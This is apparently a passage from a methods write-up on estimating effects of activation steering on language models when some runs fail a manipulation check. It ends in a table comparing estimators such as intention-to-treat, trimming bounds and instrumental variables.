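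Three different kinds of evidence would be safer, such as a judge's rating, the model's choice in an unrelated game, and its answers to a questionnaire in a separate call. Even these could share an error if steering changes only how the model describes itself. When people can recognise the state reliably, it is simpler to have them label a random sample of steered runs. Their labels directly estimate the share of reckless runs and show whether the judges make the same mistakes.

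Anti-steerable prompts and side effects also make the method's other assumptions doubtful for steering, as they do for instrumental variables.

### The methods compared

| Method | Estimand | Main assumptions | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping failed units | Effect among always-passers | The treatment changes no unit's result on the check | Outcomes of units that passed |
| Intention-to-treat | Effect of assignment on all units | Random assignment | An outcome for every unit |
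| Composite score | Effect of assignment on an outcome that includes failures | The value given to failures suits the question | Outcomes of passers and the number of failures in each arm |
| Screening before treatment | Effect of assignment on units that passed the screen | The screen doesn't change later behaviour | An early check, then new runs in both arms |
| Instrumental variables | Effect of the state on treatment-only passers | The treatment works only through the state and never takes a unit out of it; the check is accurate | An outcome and a check for every unit |
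| Trimming bounds | Range for the effect among always-passers | Random assignment | Outcomes of passers and pass rates; with two arms, the rates must total more than 100% |
| Trimming bounds with monotonicity | Range for the effect among always-passers | The treatment changes check results in one direction only | Outcomes of passers and pass rates |
| Assumed range for failures | Range for the effect on units that would pass if treated | The effect on the other units lies in the stated range; the check is accurate | An outcome for every unit and a check in the treated arm |
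| Three imperfect checks | Effect on units that would be engaged if treated | Independent errors, monotonicity, and no average effect on units never engaged | An outcome for every unit and three checks in the treated arm |
| Paired runs with two batches | Effect on prompts that pass reliably in both arms | Runs don't influence each other, and the model stays the same between batches | Two batches of runs per prompt in each arm |
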